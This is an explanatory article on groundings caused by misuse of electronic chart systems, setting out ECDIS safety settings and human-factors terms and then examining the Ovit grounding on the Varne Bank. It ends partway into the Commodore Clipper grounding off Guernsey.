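# Groundings blamed on misuse of electronic charts, and what they teach about relying on AI navigation aids

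## How an electronic chart warns of shallow water

An electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) is a shipboard computer that shows a ship's live position on an official chart. Governments accept it as a replacement for paper charts, and most large merchant ships on international voyages must carry one. To help prevent groundings, an ECDIS also compares the ship's position and course with the charted depths and sounds an alarm when the ship is about to enter water that is too shallow. The ship's officers set the depth that counts as too shallow and how far ahead the computer searches.

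Since 2008, accident investigators have described a series of groundings in which officers navigated by ECDIS and ran onto dangers that were on the chart. These are nicknamed "ECDIS-assisted groundings". Mondaq's *A series of digital navigation articles*, by a team of shipping-casualty specialists, uses the phrase for groundings caused partly by a failure to use the ECDIS properly. It lists typical deficiencies, including poor set-up, inexperienced users, sole reliance on the screen and disabled safety features. Steve Clinch, the United Kingdom's Chief Inspector of Marine Accidents, used much of the same wording, but not the nickname, in his foreword to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014). The Ovit was a tanker that ran onto a sandbank in the Dover Strait in 2013.

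The nickname's origin is less clear. The Mondaq team describes it as "not new" and credits it to nobody. *Grounding of Bulk Carrier Muros*, a paper from NGA, the United States' mapping agency, puts it in quotation marks, which suggests it was borrowed. It may be modelled on "radar-assisted collision", an older nickname for collisions between ships that had radar and misused it. *Use of electronic navigational aids*, a British government notice to mariners, warns that failures to use radar effectively have frequently led to collisions. The similarities in wording and circumstances make it plausible that one nickname came from the other, but they don't prove it.

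The word "assisted" is a joke about the equipment and a poor guide to the cause of a grounding. In Ovit's case, the MAIB cited misuse of the ECDIS along with a route that no senior officer had checked and warning buoys that nobody acted on.

### What the screen adds to paper

An officer using a paper chart draws bearings or radar ranges on it and marks where they cross. The mark shows where the ship was when the officer took those measurements, and the officer has to estimate its position until the next set. An ECDIS plots the position continuously, normally from a satellite receiver. Baerbel Beuse, writing for The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, considers this the big advantage of the equipment, because even an officer who plots constantly on paper will not notice the ship drifting off course as quickly as one who has the live position on a screen. In DMAIB's *ECDIS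 application and usability*, a study by Danish and British accident investigators, a cruise-ship master says that having radar and chart together "definitely reduces workload". Accident reports contain little about these benefits because no report is written when a crew notices the drift in time.

The second difference is that an ECDIS lets the user hide things. A paper chart shows whatever the printer put on it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, divides the contents of an electronic chart into three tiers, which IMO's *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022) list item by item:

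- The *display base* never leaves the screen. It includes the coastline, the line the user has chosen as the edge of safe water, and isolated underwater dangers that stand inside the safe water.
- The *standard display* adds buoys, beacons, channel boundaries and restricted areas, among other things.
- *All other information* appears only when the user asks for it. Spot soundings, the individual depth figures scattered over a chart, belong here.

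An officer can hide every buoy and depth figure on the chart. The definition of the display base includes the warning that it is "not intended to be sufficient for safe navigation". The same warning is in the earlier standard, resolution MSC.232(82), which IMO adopted in December 2006 and included in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its Eighty-Second Session* (2006). That resolution applies to equipment installed from 2009 onwards, and its successor only begins to replace it in 2026.

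The third difference is the alarms. A paper chart makes no sound when a ship crosses a depth line, and nobody expects it to.

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea phased in the requirement to carry an ECDIS. For new ships, it applied from July 2012 to passenger ships of at least 500 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume) and tankers of at least 3,000, from July 2013 to other cargo ships of at least 10,000, and from July 2014 to other cargo ships between 3,000 and 10,000. Existing ships had to comply by their first survey after a set date. That date was July 2014 for passenger ships, July 2015 for tankers, and July 2016, 2017 or 2018 for other cargo ships of at least 10,000 gross tonnage, starting with the largest.

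### The settings, in the order an officer meets them

An ECDIS displays official chart data called the electronic navigational chart (ENC), which comes in cells that each suit a certain range of scales. A large-scale cell shows a small area, such as a harbour approach, in detail, while a small-scale cell may cover a whole strait and omit much of the detail. An officer who zooms out, or who never loads the detailed cell, may therefore see a chart on which a shoal is hard to spot or missing.

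Under the 2006 standard, an ECDIS must indicate when a more detailed chart cell exists for the ship's position and when the user has zoomed in beyond the scale of the data. On the Maris 900, the model that Ovit carried, a pattern called "jail bars" appears across the screen to warn that the display may lack important detail. An optional auto-load feature loads the most suitable cell.

IMO's *Draft Revised Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2006) require the computer to work out its depth alarms from the most detailed data in its database, whatever scale is on the screen. An alarm can therefore be based on a more detailed chart than the one displayed, and may sound for a shoal the officer can't see. An officer who checks the screen, finds nothing there and cancels the alarm has made an understandable mistake.

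**Safety contour and safety depth.** The safety contour is the depth line that the ECDIS treats as the boundary between safe and unsafe water. To choose it, the officer needs the smallest charted depth the ship can cross:

*charted depth needed = draught + squat + margin − height of tide*

Draught is how deep the hull sits in the water, and squat is how much deeper it sits when the ship moves through shallow water. A ship that draws 8 m and squats by 1 m needs a charted depth of at least 11 m if the master wants 2 m to spare and the officer counts on no help from the tide.

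If the officer enters 11 m, the ECDIS very likely highlights a contour at some other depth, because it can only select from the depth contours in the ENC. If the chart has contours at 10 m and 20 m, the ECDIS uses the next deeper one, 20 m, because with the 10 m contour the ship could cross the highlighted line into water that is too shallow for it. MAIB gives a similar example, in which a setting of 15 m also becomes 20 m where the contours are at 10 m intervals.

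This errs on the safe side, which is surely right for a decision taken in isolation. But the ECDIS then treats all water between 11 m and 20 m as unsafe, although this ship can use it. If the planned route runs through such water, the contour alarm will sound on a safe passage, and the officer will learn that crossing the safety contour is normal.

The default makes this worse for smaller ships. If the user doesn't choose a safety contour, the 2006 standard sets it at 30 m. That may be sensible for a ship with a very deep draught, but for the ship in the example it moves the warning line out to water almost three times as deep as necessary. Ovit, with a draught of 7.9 m, was using 30 m when it grounded.

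The safety depth is a separate setting that stays at the value the officer enters. The ECDIS shows in bold any spot sounding equal to or shallower than that value. With the contour at 20 m and the safety depth at 11 m, an officer can see which parts of the "unsafe" band are actually too shallow. But soundings appear only on request, and an officer who hides them to tidy the screen loses the one feature that compensates for the coarse contour.

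The Maris 900 also uses the safety depth for a "grounding alarm", which goes off when the charted depth *at the ship's position* is less than the safety depth. Because the ship has to reach the shallow water before this alarm can go off, advance warning has to come from the look-ahead zone.

The **look-ahead zone** is the area in front of the ship that the ECDIS searches for dangers. Makers also call it a guard zone or safety frame. The 2006 standard requires an alarm if the ship will cross the safety contour within a time the mariner sets. On the Maris 900, the mariner also sets an angle, and the time and angle define a cone that spreads out from the bow.

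The cone's length is the ship's speed multiplied by the time the officer sets. At 12 knots (12 nautical miles an hour), a ship covers 12 × 5/60 = 1 nautical mile in 5 minutes, so a setting of 5 minutes and 50 degrees gives a cone that reaches 1 nautical mile ahead and 25 degrees to either side of the bow. Its far end is about 0.85 nautical miles across. If the officer changes the time to 15 minutes, the cone reaches 3 nautical miles ahead and its far end is about 2.5 nautical miles across.

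Neither setting is correct everywhere. In the open sea, the longer cone gives the officer 15 minutes to identify a danger and turn away. In a channel a mile wide, it overlaps the shallows on both sides nearly all the time, so the officer learns hardly anything from the alarm. The shorter cone sets off fewer alarms there but leaves less time to react. A careful officer has to shorten the cone when entering a channel and remember to lengthen it again in open water.

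The search also treats different dangers differently. Crossing the safety contour demands an alarm. For an isolated rock or wreck in otherwise deep water, the draft standard demands only an indication, and an indication may be silent. (A maker is free to add a sound.)

Cross-track distance (XTD) is how far the ship has strayed to one side of its planned route, which an officer lays out as a series of straight or curved legs. The officer sets a limit on this distance, and an alarm sounds when the ship exceeds it. If the limit is too tight, the alarm sounds each time the ship alters course for traffic, but if it is too wide, the ship can leave the channel without setting off the alarm. OCIMF's *Recommendations on Usage of ECDIS and Preventing Incidents* (2020), from an association of oil companies that charter and inspect tankers, lists limits that extend beyond the navigable water among the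 faults found in incidents and inspections.

The cross-track distance (XTD) alarm sounds when a ship strays more than a set distance from its planned route, whatever the depth of the water. If the route passes over a sandbank, a ship that follows it exactly will not set off the alarm.

The planned route needs checking before departure. The electronic chart's route check lists charted dangers within a user-defined distance either side of the track. If the safety contour is set too deep, the list fills with crossings of water that is deep enough for the ship. If the search distance is too small, the check misses shoals just beside the track. The 2006 standard requires only an indication when a planned route crosses the safety contour, so it does not prevent an officer from approving such a route.

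OCIMF found that some officers ignored the alerts, skipped this function or ran it on a small-scale chart. But it also found that the function produced too many alerts and was too complex to use, so it would be a little unfair to blame only the officers' carelessness. The findings suggest a laborious remedy, in which the navigating officer and the master both work through the list of alerts and inspect each leg by eye.

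### Alarms and indications

The officer of the watch, who is in charge of navigating the ship at a given time, now has to respond to whatever the ECDIS produces. The 2006 standard mandates five alarms:

- **Crossing the safety contour:** the ship will cross it within the time that the user has set.
- **Deviation from route:** the ship has exceeded the XTD limit.
- **Positioning system failure:** the ECDIS has lost its source of position.
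- **Approach to a critical point:** the ship has come within a set time or distance of a point that the planner marked on the route.
- **Different geodetic datum:** the positioning system and the chart use different reference grids, so the ship may appear in the wrong place.

Of these, only the safety contour alarm concerns water depth. It is also the alarm that depends most on the user, since a poorly chosen contour or look-ahead time can make it sound constantly or make it useless.

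Under the standard, an alarm uses sound, or sound and light, to announce a condition that requires attention. An indication is visual and gives information about the state of the equipment or its settings. The difference matters most at night, when an officer who is properly looking out of the window will hear an alarm but won't see a line of text. The zoom warnings, the notice that the ECDIS has substituted a deeper contour, and the notice that a planned route crosses the safety contour are all indications, so most of the help that an ECDIS gives with its own configuration is silent. IMO's 2022 standards keep the contour and route-deviation alarms and reduce the other three alarms to "warnings", which have a lower priority.

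When an officer acknowledges an alarm on the Maris 900, the sound stops, the message stays in a panel on the screen, and the same alarm will not sound again for as long as the ship remains outside the limit. The design is reasonable, because nobody could work beside an alarm that never stopped. But if the contour is set much too deep, the alarm sounds far from danger. The officer rightly judges that there is plenty of water, acknowledges the alarm, and may hear nothing more from it as the water gets shallower.

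### Names for the human part

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, has three terms for what can go wrong when an officer uses such a system.

*Alarm fatigue* is the habit of silencing or ignoring alarms after many that did not matter. Even diligent officers can develop it. If nineteen contour alarms in twenty concern water that is deep enough, a quick acknowledgement is the right response nineteen times, and the habit will be well established by the twentieth. Mondaq's casualty team says a later update to the chart display has partly fixed the problem, but ships without the update still have too many alarms. OCIMF found that some officers acknowledged alerts without investigating them and that, in other cases, somebody had disabled the audible alarms. Its findings draw on 18 incident investigations and on ship inspections, but they don't include counts of how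 often either happened.

*Automation bias* means accepting an automated aid's output, or treating its silence as a sign of safety, without checking other evidence. An officer may steer along a wrong planned line because it is on the screen, or fail to act because no alarm has sounded. The second error is especially easy to make with an ECDIS, because the officer hears the same silence whether the water is deep, the look-ahead time is too short, the speaker has failed, or the officer acknowledged the relevant alarm an hour earlier.

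*Complacency* means monitoring a system less closely than it warrants because it has usually worked. It overlaps with automation bias, and either term can often describe the same accident. But a complacent officer isn't looking at the radar, the echo sounder or the buoys, whereas a biased officer may see them and still follow the electronic chart.

Alarm fatigue, a kind of distrust, doesn't protect an officer against automation bias, a kind of excessive trust, because the two can apply to different parts of the same display. An officer can dismiss every alarm as noise and still completely trust the ship symbol and the line in front of it. A study of deck officers' errors in training simulators, by Pipchenko, Burenkov and colleagues, gives some evidence of how much officers rely on that symbol. When the electronic position feed failed, the likelihood of grounding rose sharply at every rank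 and level of experience, although the officers still had a fully working radar and an ECDIS that could estimate the position from course and speed.

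## Ovit, 2013: a route planned across a sandbank

Ovit was a chemical tanker, 117 m long and two years old, with a crew of 14. In September 2013 it was taking 9,500 tonnes of vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Brindisi, Italy. It carried no paper charts. The officers navigated with a Maris 900 ECDIS, which had a planning screen beside the chart table and a monitoring screen in front of the watchkeeper's chair.

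Ovit's route went down the Dover Strait and straight over the Varne Bank, a sandbank with lit buoys on either side. MAIB reconstructed the night from the ship's voyage data recorder, the coastguard's radio exchanges and the ECDIS. The ECDIS was surprisingly little help because its logbook was switched off, and even the maker's technical staff could recover only one of the ship's positions from that morning.

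### The night of 18 September

At 0230 (UTC, two hours behind the ship's clocks) the chief officer took over the watch, and a deck cadet joined him as lookout. The ship was on autopilot, making 12 to 13 knots. The chief officer set the ECDIS to roughly the same scale as the 12-nautical-mile range on the radar next to it, and sat down where he could see both. He didn't check the route for dangers, so he didn't know that it crossed a bank.

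At 0251 Ovit crossed the 30 m depth contour, the safety contour on its ECDIS, without harm. At about 0300 the autopilot heading changed to 225°, south-west.

At 0411 an alarm sounded at Dover Coastguard because Ovit was heading into a monitored zone around the bank. The operator cancelled the alarm and went back to a radio conversation with another vessel. At 0417 Ovit passed close to the Varne Light Float and crossed the 30 m contour again. As the ship approached the bank, the cadet noticed flashing white lights ahead through his binoculars. He didn't identify them or mention them to the chief officer.

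The ship passed over a charted depth of 13 m at 0427. From 0432 it slowed, and at 0434 it stopped on the bank.

The chief officer didn't realise the ship had grounded. When an engineering alarm sounded at 0437, he concluded that the machinery had failed. He set both propulsion levers to zero, telephoned the master, who stayed in his cabin, and asked the second engineer to check the engines. At 0443 the engineer told him he could have power from the starboard propulsion unit. He moved the lever ahead, and when the ship didn't move, he assumed the engines were still at fault.

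At 0449 the coastguard called to say that Ovit might be on the Varne Bank. The chief officer answered that he had an engine breakdown and needed about five minutes. The operator asked how much water was under the ship. He gave its draught, 7.9 m, and when the operator asked again he paused and said about 10 m. By then the ship had been aground for 16 minutes. At about 0453 he zoomed in on the ECDIS, saw shallow water all around the ship's position, and realised it was aground. He didn't tell the coastguard. At 0507 the operator asked him outright whether the ship was aground, and he replied that there was "a possibility".

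The tide lifted Ovit off soon after 0716. Nobody was hurt, no cargo leaked, and the hull lost some of its coating. The timing was lucky because Ovit had run aground about half an hour before low water. The tide had only 0.3 m left to fall and was due to rise by more than 5 m over the next five hours.

### How the route came to cross the bank

The second officer, who was the ship's navigator, had expected to go home from Hamburg on 14 September, but the crew change fell through. The master assumed the second officer would soon leave and had the third officer plan the passage instead. The third officer, on his first contract since qualifying, drew up the route on 15 September at anchor off Rotterdam. It had 47 waypoints over about 2,750 nautical miles, and he planned it without guidance from the master or supervision from the second officer. MAIB considered it reasonable to give him the job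 but "astonishing" that nobody helped him.

The officer checked the route by scrolling along each leg and zooming in. This method finds a danger only if the officer looks in the right place at the right scale, and there are many places to check between Rotterdam and the Adriatic. The investigators thought that a diligent officer should still have found the Varne this way. On the company's planning checklist, he ticked "no" beside a question about routing hazards. He didn't fill in the company's other checklist, which was for ships with ECDIS.

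The Maris 900's route check could have found the hazards for him. It comes up automatically when an officer activates a finished plan. After the accident, investigators opened the route-check page for Ovit's route and found a large number of potential hazards listed, including the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank. A notice at the top warned that the route was unsafe. But the bottom left of the page also showed the words "no alarms", which referred to the data coming into the system, not the route. When the investigators showed the page to Ovit's officers, they took "no alarms" to mean that there were no hazards along the route.

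The officers gave their interpretation of the page after the accident, and the investigators didn't establish that anybody had studied it before departure, so the evidence doesn't quite show that the badly placed label put the ship on the bank. The officers' interpretation does suggest that they would have been reassured if they had consulted the page, which reflects nearly as badly on the design.

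The route check may also have searched too narrow an area. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017), about a cargo ship with the same model of ECDIS, states that the check searches a strip on either side of the planned line, and that the cross-track distance (XTD) limit determines the strip's width. Ovit's limit was 0.00 nautical miles, so the strip presumably had no width. The check found the Varne because the line ran directly over it, but it might have missed a bank just beside the line.

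The master and the chief officer should also have checked the route after the third officer, but neither did. The company's procedures made the master responsible for assessing it before departure, and international watchkeeping standards require a relieving officer to note the dangers expected during the watch.

### Settings that hid the bank

The company's safety manual had a formula for the safety contour:

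*(draught + squat) × 1.5 = (7.9 + 1) × 1.5 = 13.35 m*

The multiplier adds 50% to the ship's draught under way, a margin of 4.45 m here. If an officer had entered 13.35 m, the ECDIS would have used the next deeper contour on the chart, 20 m. The setting was 30 m, the factory default. MAIB compared the two displays and found that the 20 m contour showed much more clearly where the safe water was. The investigators thought that with the contour at 30 m, ships crossed it routinely and officers probably often ignored the crossings.

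The safety depth, which controls which soundings appear in bold, was 13 m. That is so close to the formula's result that somebody may have calculated the right value and entered it for the safety depth but not the safety contour, though this is a guess. The mistake would be easy to make because the safety contour is on a page with several other depth settings that look the same. The investigators criticised the manufacturer for not emphasising the safety contour, the most important of these settings.

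The ECDIS was using a chart cell that was too coarse, compiled at 1:350,000, on which a nautical mile is about 5 mm long. A cell at 1:45,000, where a mile is about 4 cm, was on board, but the feature that loads the best available cell was off. The chief officer had matched the ECDIS to the radar, which put the display at about 1:152,000 and enlarged the coarse data to more than twice its proper size. This triggered the over-zoom warning, the "jail bars" across the screen. He could hardly have missed them, and the investigators concluded that he didn't know what they meant. Matching the two screens was understandable because it makes them easier to compare, but it left him with a chart that lacked safety-critical detail.

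An XTD limit of 0.00 meant that the ship was outside its limit whenever it was off the line by any distance, which was almost always. The system's log contained numerous XTD alarms. A sensible limit wouldn't have prevented the grounding, because the line itself led onto the bank, and Ovit was only 202 m to one side of it when it stopped. But the zero limit could make the grounding alert easier to miss. A photograph of the screen, taken while the ship was aground, shows both a grounding alert and "XTD out limits" active. An officer glancing at that panel would have seen the grounding alert beside a message that was nearly always there.

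### The missing contour alarm

The photograph is also evidence that the ECDIS didn't raise the alarm that IMO's standard requires when a ship crosses its safety contour. Ovit had crossed its contour 17 minutes before grounding, but no contour alarm was on the screen.

The look-ahead zone covered 50 degrees and 15 minutes, which should have been ample. On the same settings page, the option to "display and highlight dangers" was set to "never", which an officer could reasonably take as a way to reduce clutter. According to MAIB, the Maris 900 should sound the contour alarm even when the officer chooses not to highlight dangers, but the investigators thought it "almost certain" that the "never" setting had disabled it.

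Tests on the same model three years later, during MAIB's Muros investigation, point to another possible cause. They showed that the contour alarm worked only if the look-ahead zone was active and the safety depth was at least as deep as the safety contour. The equipment accepted a shallower safety depth, although the operator's manual said not to set one. Ovit's safety depth was 13 m and its safety contour was 30 m. The Muros report doesn't apply this result to Ovit, and the two ships may have had different versions of the software. If it does apply, Ovit's contour alarm would have stayed off whatever the officers had chosen in the "display and highlight" menu. Under either explanation, a setting that seemed to affect only the display turned off the main defence against grounding.

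Ovit crossed the 30 m contour at 0417 and was over a charted depth of 13 m at 0427, so it must have crossed the 20 m contour between those times. With the safety contour set to 20 m and a look-ahead of 15 minutes, the alarm should have sounded by about 0412, at least 22 minutes before the grounding. With the contour set to 30 m, it should have sounded by about 0402. But at that setting it would also have sounded before the harmless crossing at 0251, and the chief officer might have learned to dismiss it by 0402.

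### Was the sound "disabled"?

None of these alarms could have sounded anyway. The investigators' online summary, MAIB's *Grounding of oil/chemical tanker Ovit* (2014), lists among its safety lessons that "the audible alarm was disabled", which suggests that somebody on board switched it off.

In the full report, which is more careful, inspectors found that either nobody had configured the communications port that carries the alarm signal to the speaker, or somebody had later undone the configuration. The installer had certified in April 2011 that all configuration was complete and that the system had passed its sea trial. The hard drive showed that the other settings were correct at installation. MAIB couldn't determine whether the alarm had ever worked or whether somebody had tampered with it, but concluded that the officers had used the ECDIS without sound for a considerable time. They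 knew about the fault and hadn't reported it, although the company had a procedure for reporting defects and instructed its ships to keep the alarms on.

The evidence doesn't show whether somebody silenced the speaker or the installer never connected it. If somebody silenced it, noise was probably the reason, and Ovit is an example of alarm fatigue. If it was never connected, the officers can't have grown tired of the alarm because they never heard it, and the fault lies partly with those who supplied and approved the equipment.

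Whatever its origin, this fault muted every alarm on the ECDIS, including the grounding alarm, which didn't need the look-ahead zone. In the investigators' reconstruction, the grounding alarm activated at 0427, seven minutes before the ship grounded. At 12 knots, the ship would travel 1.4 nautical miles in that time, which is probably enough for a ship of this size to turn away.

Two other devices on the bridge might have sounded an alarm. The watch alarm, which sounds if the officer shows no sign of activity, was off, though it probably would not have helped because nothing suggests that the chief officer was asleep. The echo sounder measures the actual depth under the hull, so mistakes in the ECDIS settings could not have affected its readings, but nobody had set a depth at which it should raise an alarm.

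### What the officers could see

MAIB replayed the ship's track in a simulator at Warsash Maritime Academy to find out what was visible from the bridge. The investigators used two ECDIS, one with Ovit's settings and the other set up as well as possible. Neither was a Maris like Ovit's, so the exercise is better evidence about the view from the bridge than about how Ovit's own ECDIS worked.

It was still dark that morning, and visibility was good. The Varne Light Float came into view at just over 10 nautical miles, and the cardinal buoys marking the east and west sides of the bank appeared at 5 miles. The lights on cardinal buoys flash in patterns that show which side the safe water is on. At 12 knots, the crew had 25 minutes, which the investigators judged ample time to identify the buoys, discover the mistake in the route and turn.

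They were less sure that the cadet could have prevented the grounding by speaking up. The chief officer either wasn't looking out of the window or wasn't comparing what he saw with the radar and the chart, so he might not have understood what the lights meant. He was using the ECDIS only to check whether the ship was on its planned route, and the ship was never far off it.

This looks like automation bias. The ship symbol stayed near the planned track and no alarm sounded, so he had no reason from the display to doubt the route. His certainty that the ship was in deep water would also explain why he blamed the engines when it stopped, and kept blaming them even after the engineer had given him power and the coastguard had named the bank.

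### The alarm that did sound

Dover Coastguard watches the Varne Bank as part of its radar and radio service for ships in the strait. Its system projects each ship's course six minutes ahead. If the projected course enters the zone around the bank, an alarm sounds in the operations room and the ship's symbol flashes red. The operator is then supposed to find out what the crew intends to do and warn them if necessary.

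The operator can respond in two ways. "Acknowledge" stops the sound, but the symbol keeps flashing and the alarm sounds again when the ship itself enters the zone. "Authorise" permanently stops both the flashing and the alarm, and is for ships that can cross the bank safely and have permission to do so. At 0411 the operator, a trainee who was busy on the radio, chose "authorise".

MAIB traced this to how the coastguard ran its operations room. The procedure for the Varne alarm existed only as an email sent that April, and the operators' training didn't specifically cover it. The watch needed at least four qualified people and had three. The watch manager and the only qualified watch officer were on a meal break, and the manager hadn't put anybody in charge. Staff shortages were chronic, and local managers had already reported the risk to headquarters. Dover Coastguard later wrote a formal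 procedure and allowed only watch managers to authorise a crossing.

The coastguard easily reached Ovit by radio after the grounding, so the investigators thought that a clear warning at 0411 would have had a good chance of preventing the accident. Unlike the ship's alarms, the shore alarm was loud, concerned a real danger, sounded 23 minutes before the grounding, and didn't depend on anything that Ovit's officers had set, but one wrong choice from a menu made it ineffective.

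### Certificates and inspections

All of Ovit's officers had taken a generic ECDIS course and a course on the Maris 900, taught by the Istanbul firm that had also installed the ship's equipment. MAIB concluded that this training was "either ineffective, or insufficient, or both".

One reason may be that the master couldn't use the ECDIS himself. He had been a qualified master for eight years, but Ovit was his first ship with ECDIS as the main means of navigation. The course on the Maris 900 mixed senior and junior officers, and he was embarrassed to ask questions in front of the juniors. After three months on board he still hadn't learned to use the equipment, so he depended on his junior officers' work and couldn't check it. They didn't know how to use the ECDIS properly either.

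Inspectors missed all these problems. The company's own audit in August 2012 found the officers familiar with ECDIS. In November 2012 an inspection by Malta, where the ship was registered, noted that the officers lacked certificates for the ECDIS model on board. A survey of the safety equipment in July 2013 reported no problems with the navigation equipment. By September 2013 the officers on board had the missing certificates, so an inspector checking paperwork would have found nothing wrong.

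The last inspection under OCIMF's tanker programme took place on 8 September, ten days before the grounding. The inspector found an out-of-date volume of sailing directions and a compass repeater that didn't work. He or she also reported that the passage plan was well prepared, that the officers held ECDIS certificates and that the company's manual had detailed ECDIS procedures.

In fairness to the inspector, the inspection took place before the third officer planned the route to Brindisi, when the second officer was still doing the navigator's work. An inspection can only sample what happens on a ship. But anybody could have made the inspector's two discoveries by reading a cover or looking at a dial. An inspector has to set off an alarm to find a dead speaker, and has to ask an officer to explain the route check to find out whether the officer understands it. The investigators pointed out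 that many auditors have no background in navigation, and that some who do have never trained on ECDIS.

### Crew or design?

The case against the crew is strong. No senior officer looked at the route. The chief officer ignored the jail bars, the cadet didn't report the lights he saw, and everyone tolerated an alarm they knew didn't work. The company's manual required them to keep the alarms on and run the route check, and it included instructions for calculating the safety contour. Morale was low, and MAIB called the management on board "dysfunctional". Officers with these habits could probably have run aground with paper charts too. In 2006 the bulk carrier Lowlands Maine hit the same bank after its chief officer turned towards it to get back on track. His relief plotted the ship's position, saw that it was back on track, and didn't change the heading. The investigators' short account doesn't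 mention an ECDIS.

The equipment was arguably at fault too, because it made serious mistakes easy to make and hard to notice. Its default safety contour was far too deep for this ship, and it accepted an XTD limit of zero. A display option probably turned off a mandatory alarm, and the page meant to warn of the bank showed a harmless notice about input data. The container ship LT Cortesia had also grounded on the Varne, in January 2008, and German investigators found unsuitable contour and alarm settings on its ECDIS.

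In his foreword, Chief Inspector Steve Clinch called the officers' knowledge of the ECDIS "wholly inadequate". He also wrote that approved equipment could run "with key safety features disabled or circumvented". Training and company culture could only partly make up for this, he wrote, and some people will use a system badly as long as it allows them to.

The crew's failures explain the grounding better than the design of the ECDIS does. A competent officer using the same ECDIS with the same settings would very probably have looked at the route on a proper chart or recognised the buoys, and the ship would have passed the bank safely. If the same crew had had a working speaker, a safety contour at 20 m and a contour alarm that no other setting had turned off, an alarm would have sounded by about 0412. The chief officer acted straight away when the engineering alarm sounded at 0437, which is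 some evidence that he would have reacted, but he might have cancelled a contour alarm as the coastguard's trainee cancelled the one ashore. The design does explain why so many safeguards could be missing at once without troubling anyone on the bridge.

Other accounts of the case mostly held the crew responsible. Steamship Mutual, an insurer, titled its commentary *The Importance of ECDIS Training and Familiarisation, and Good Watch-Keeping Practice*. The Maritime Executive, a trade publication, used the nickname in its title, *ECDIS Assisted Grounding Investigated* (2014). The Nautical Institute's *ECDIS unassisted grounding* (2015) prefers the opposite term because, its editor argues, officers who use the equipment so poorly aren't getting any assistance from it.

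The investigators recommended that the ECDIS maker, Marine Information Systems, protect the recorded track, make the importance of the safety contour clear to users, and ensure that the contour alarm goes off as the standard requires. The company issued a software upgrade that keeps the logbook recording at all times, but it disagreed about the alarm. MAIB's annual report (2015) recorded the recommendation as partially accepted. The company maintained that the ECDIS met IMO's standards and that the alarm had failed because of inadequate installation. The investigators accepted this and closed the matter.

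The maker's answer explains the silent speaker well but the missing contour alarm poorly, because the faulty port carried only sound, and the XTD and grounding alarms still appeared on the screen. Bad installation could explain the missing contour alarm only if the installer had also chosen "never" or entered the mismatched depths, and nobody has shown that the installer did either.

When Muros grounded in December 2016, the same option on its Maris 900 was again set to "never". MAIB acknowledged that its earlier reports had focused on operators' ability to use the system, and wrote that the widespread disabling of automatic functions pointed to wider problems with the design. According to the Department for Transport, the mismatch between how ECDIS was meant to be used and how it was actually used led British and Danish investigators to study crews' use of it at sea.

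## Commodore Clipper, 2014: alarms switched off across a fleet

The company that ran the ferry Commodore Clipper had let crews turn off the ECDIS alarm sound on every ship in its fleet, and it could explain why. On Ovit, by contrast, investigators never found out who had silenced the ECDIS or whether it had ever made a sound.

The ferry was 129.5 m long and had sailed between Portsmouth and the Channel Islands since 1999. On 14 July 2014, with 31 passengers and 39 crew on board, it ran over a charted shoal off Guernsey at 18 knots, in daylight and good visibility. The fullest account is MAIB's *The grounding and flooding of the ro-ro ferry Commodore Clipper* (2015).

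Commodore Clipper had three officers and a helmsman on the bridge, whereas Ovit's chief officer had been on watch at night with a cadet, unaware that his route crossed a bank. Commodore Clipper's master was 60, had regularly commanded the ship since it entered service, and had held a licence to pilot his own ship into St Peter Port since 1991. The chief officer held the same licence, and the officer of the watch had stayed to help after handing over to the master. They all had a good idea of where the ship was, but they didn't know where the safe water ended.

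### A hundred yards off the line

The ferry approached from the north through the Little Russel, a channel with steep granite shoals between Guernsey and the island of Herm. Crews navigate it mainly by eye. A ship that keeps two marks lined up, one above the other, on a bearing of 220° passes west of a rock called the Roustel.

The master had picked one of the company's approved routes, which followed this line past the Roustel. The company had certified the route as safe for its ships at every state of the tide. After leaving Portsmouth, he had asked for the ship to arrive about half an hour early to allow more time in port for divers to inspect the hull and for a lifeboat drill.

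At 1510 he turned to 215° to bring the ship onto the line. It crossed the line at 1512, and he ordered 220° again, then 222°, 224° and 226°. A tidal stream of 2 to 3 knots was pushing the ship south-south-east, so it moved along 218° when the helmsman steered 222°, and along 220° when he steered 224°. The ship started to close the line again only on 226°, a minute before the grounding. A larger and earlier turn would have brought it back in time.

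The master and the chief officer saw that the ship was to port of its planned track. The chief officer left his seat to check the marks from the middle of the bridge, and the officer of the watch went to the port side to watch the ship pass the Roustel beacon. At 1515 a noisy vibration shook the ship for nine seconds. The ship was about 100 yards to port of the track, and MAIB estimated that there were about 50 yards of safe water on that side.

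### The master's sum

The shoal had a charted depth of 5.2 m, and the master knew about it. The ship drew 5.0 m, the company required at least 1.0 m under the keel, and he took the height of tide as about 1.0 m:

*water needed = 5.0 + 1.0 = 6.0 m*

*water available = 5.2 + 1.0 = 6.2 m*

He concluded that the ship could cross the shoal, so he didn't regard it as a danger.

The sum leaves out squat. A poster on the bridge gave an allowance of 1.18 m, which the investigators rounded to 1.2 m. The company's manual had a formula for the safety depth that included squat, and with the actual tide of 0.9 m it gives:

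*safety depth = draught + clearance + squat − tide = 5.0 + 1.0 + 1.2 − 0.9 = 6.3 m*

On that tide, the ship should not have crossed any charted depth of 6.3 m or less.

The chart could also be wrong. An ENC shows the accuracy of its surveys as a category of zone of confidence (CATZOC). The depths in the Little Russel came from echo soundings made in the 1960s, and their grade, B, allows for an error of 1.2 m either way. Adding that margin raises the limit from 6.3 m to 7.5 m. A survey in March 2014 had found only 4.6 m at the shoal, but the United Kingdom Hydrographic Office, which makes the charts, had received the data two weeks before the accident and was still processing it.

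| Version of the sum | Water needed | Water available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The master's, without squat | 6.0 m | 6.2 m | 0.2 m to spare |
| With squat and a tide of 0.9 m | 7.2 m | 6.1 m | 1.1 m short |
| The same, if the chart is wrong by the full 1.2 m | 7.2 m | 4.9 m | 2.3 m short |
| The same, with the depth from the 2014 survey | 7.2 m | 5.5 m | 1.7 m short |

The "water needed" includes the 1 m clearance. Without that clearance, the ship had an effective draught of 6.2 m in 5.5 m of water, and it broke the tops off two granite pinnacles. Even if the chart had been right, the water would have been only 6.1 m deep, so the old survey made the grounding worse but probably didn't cause it.

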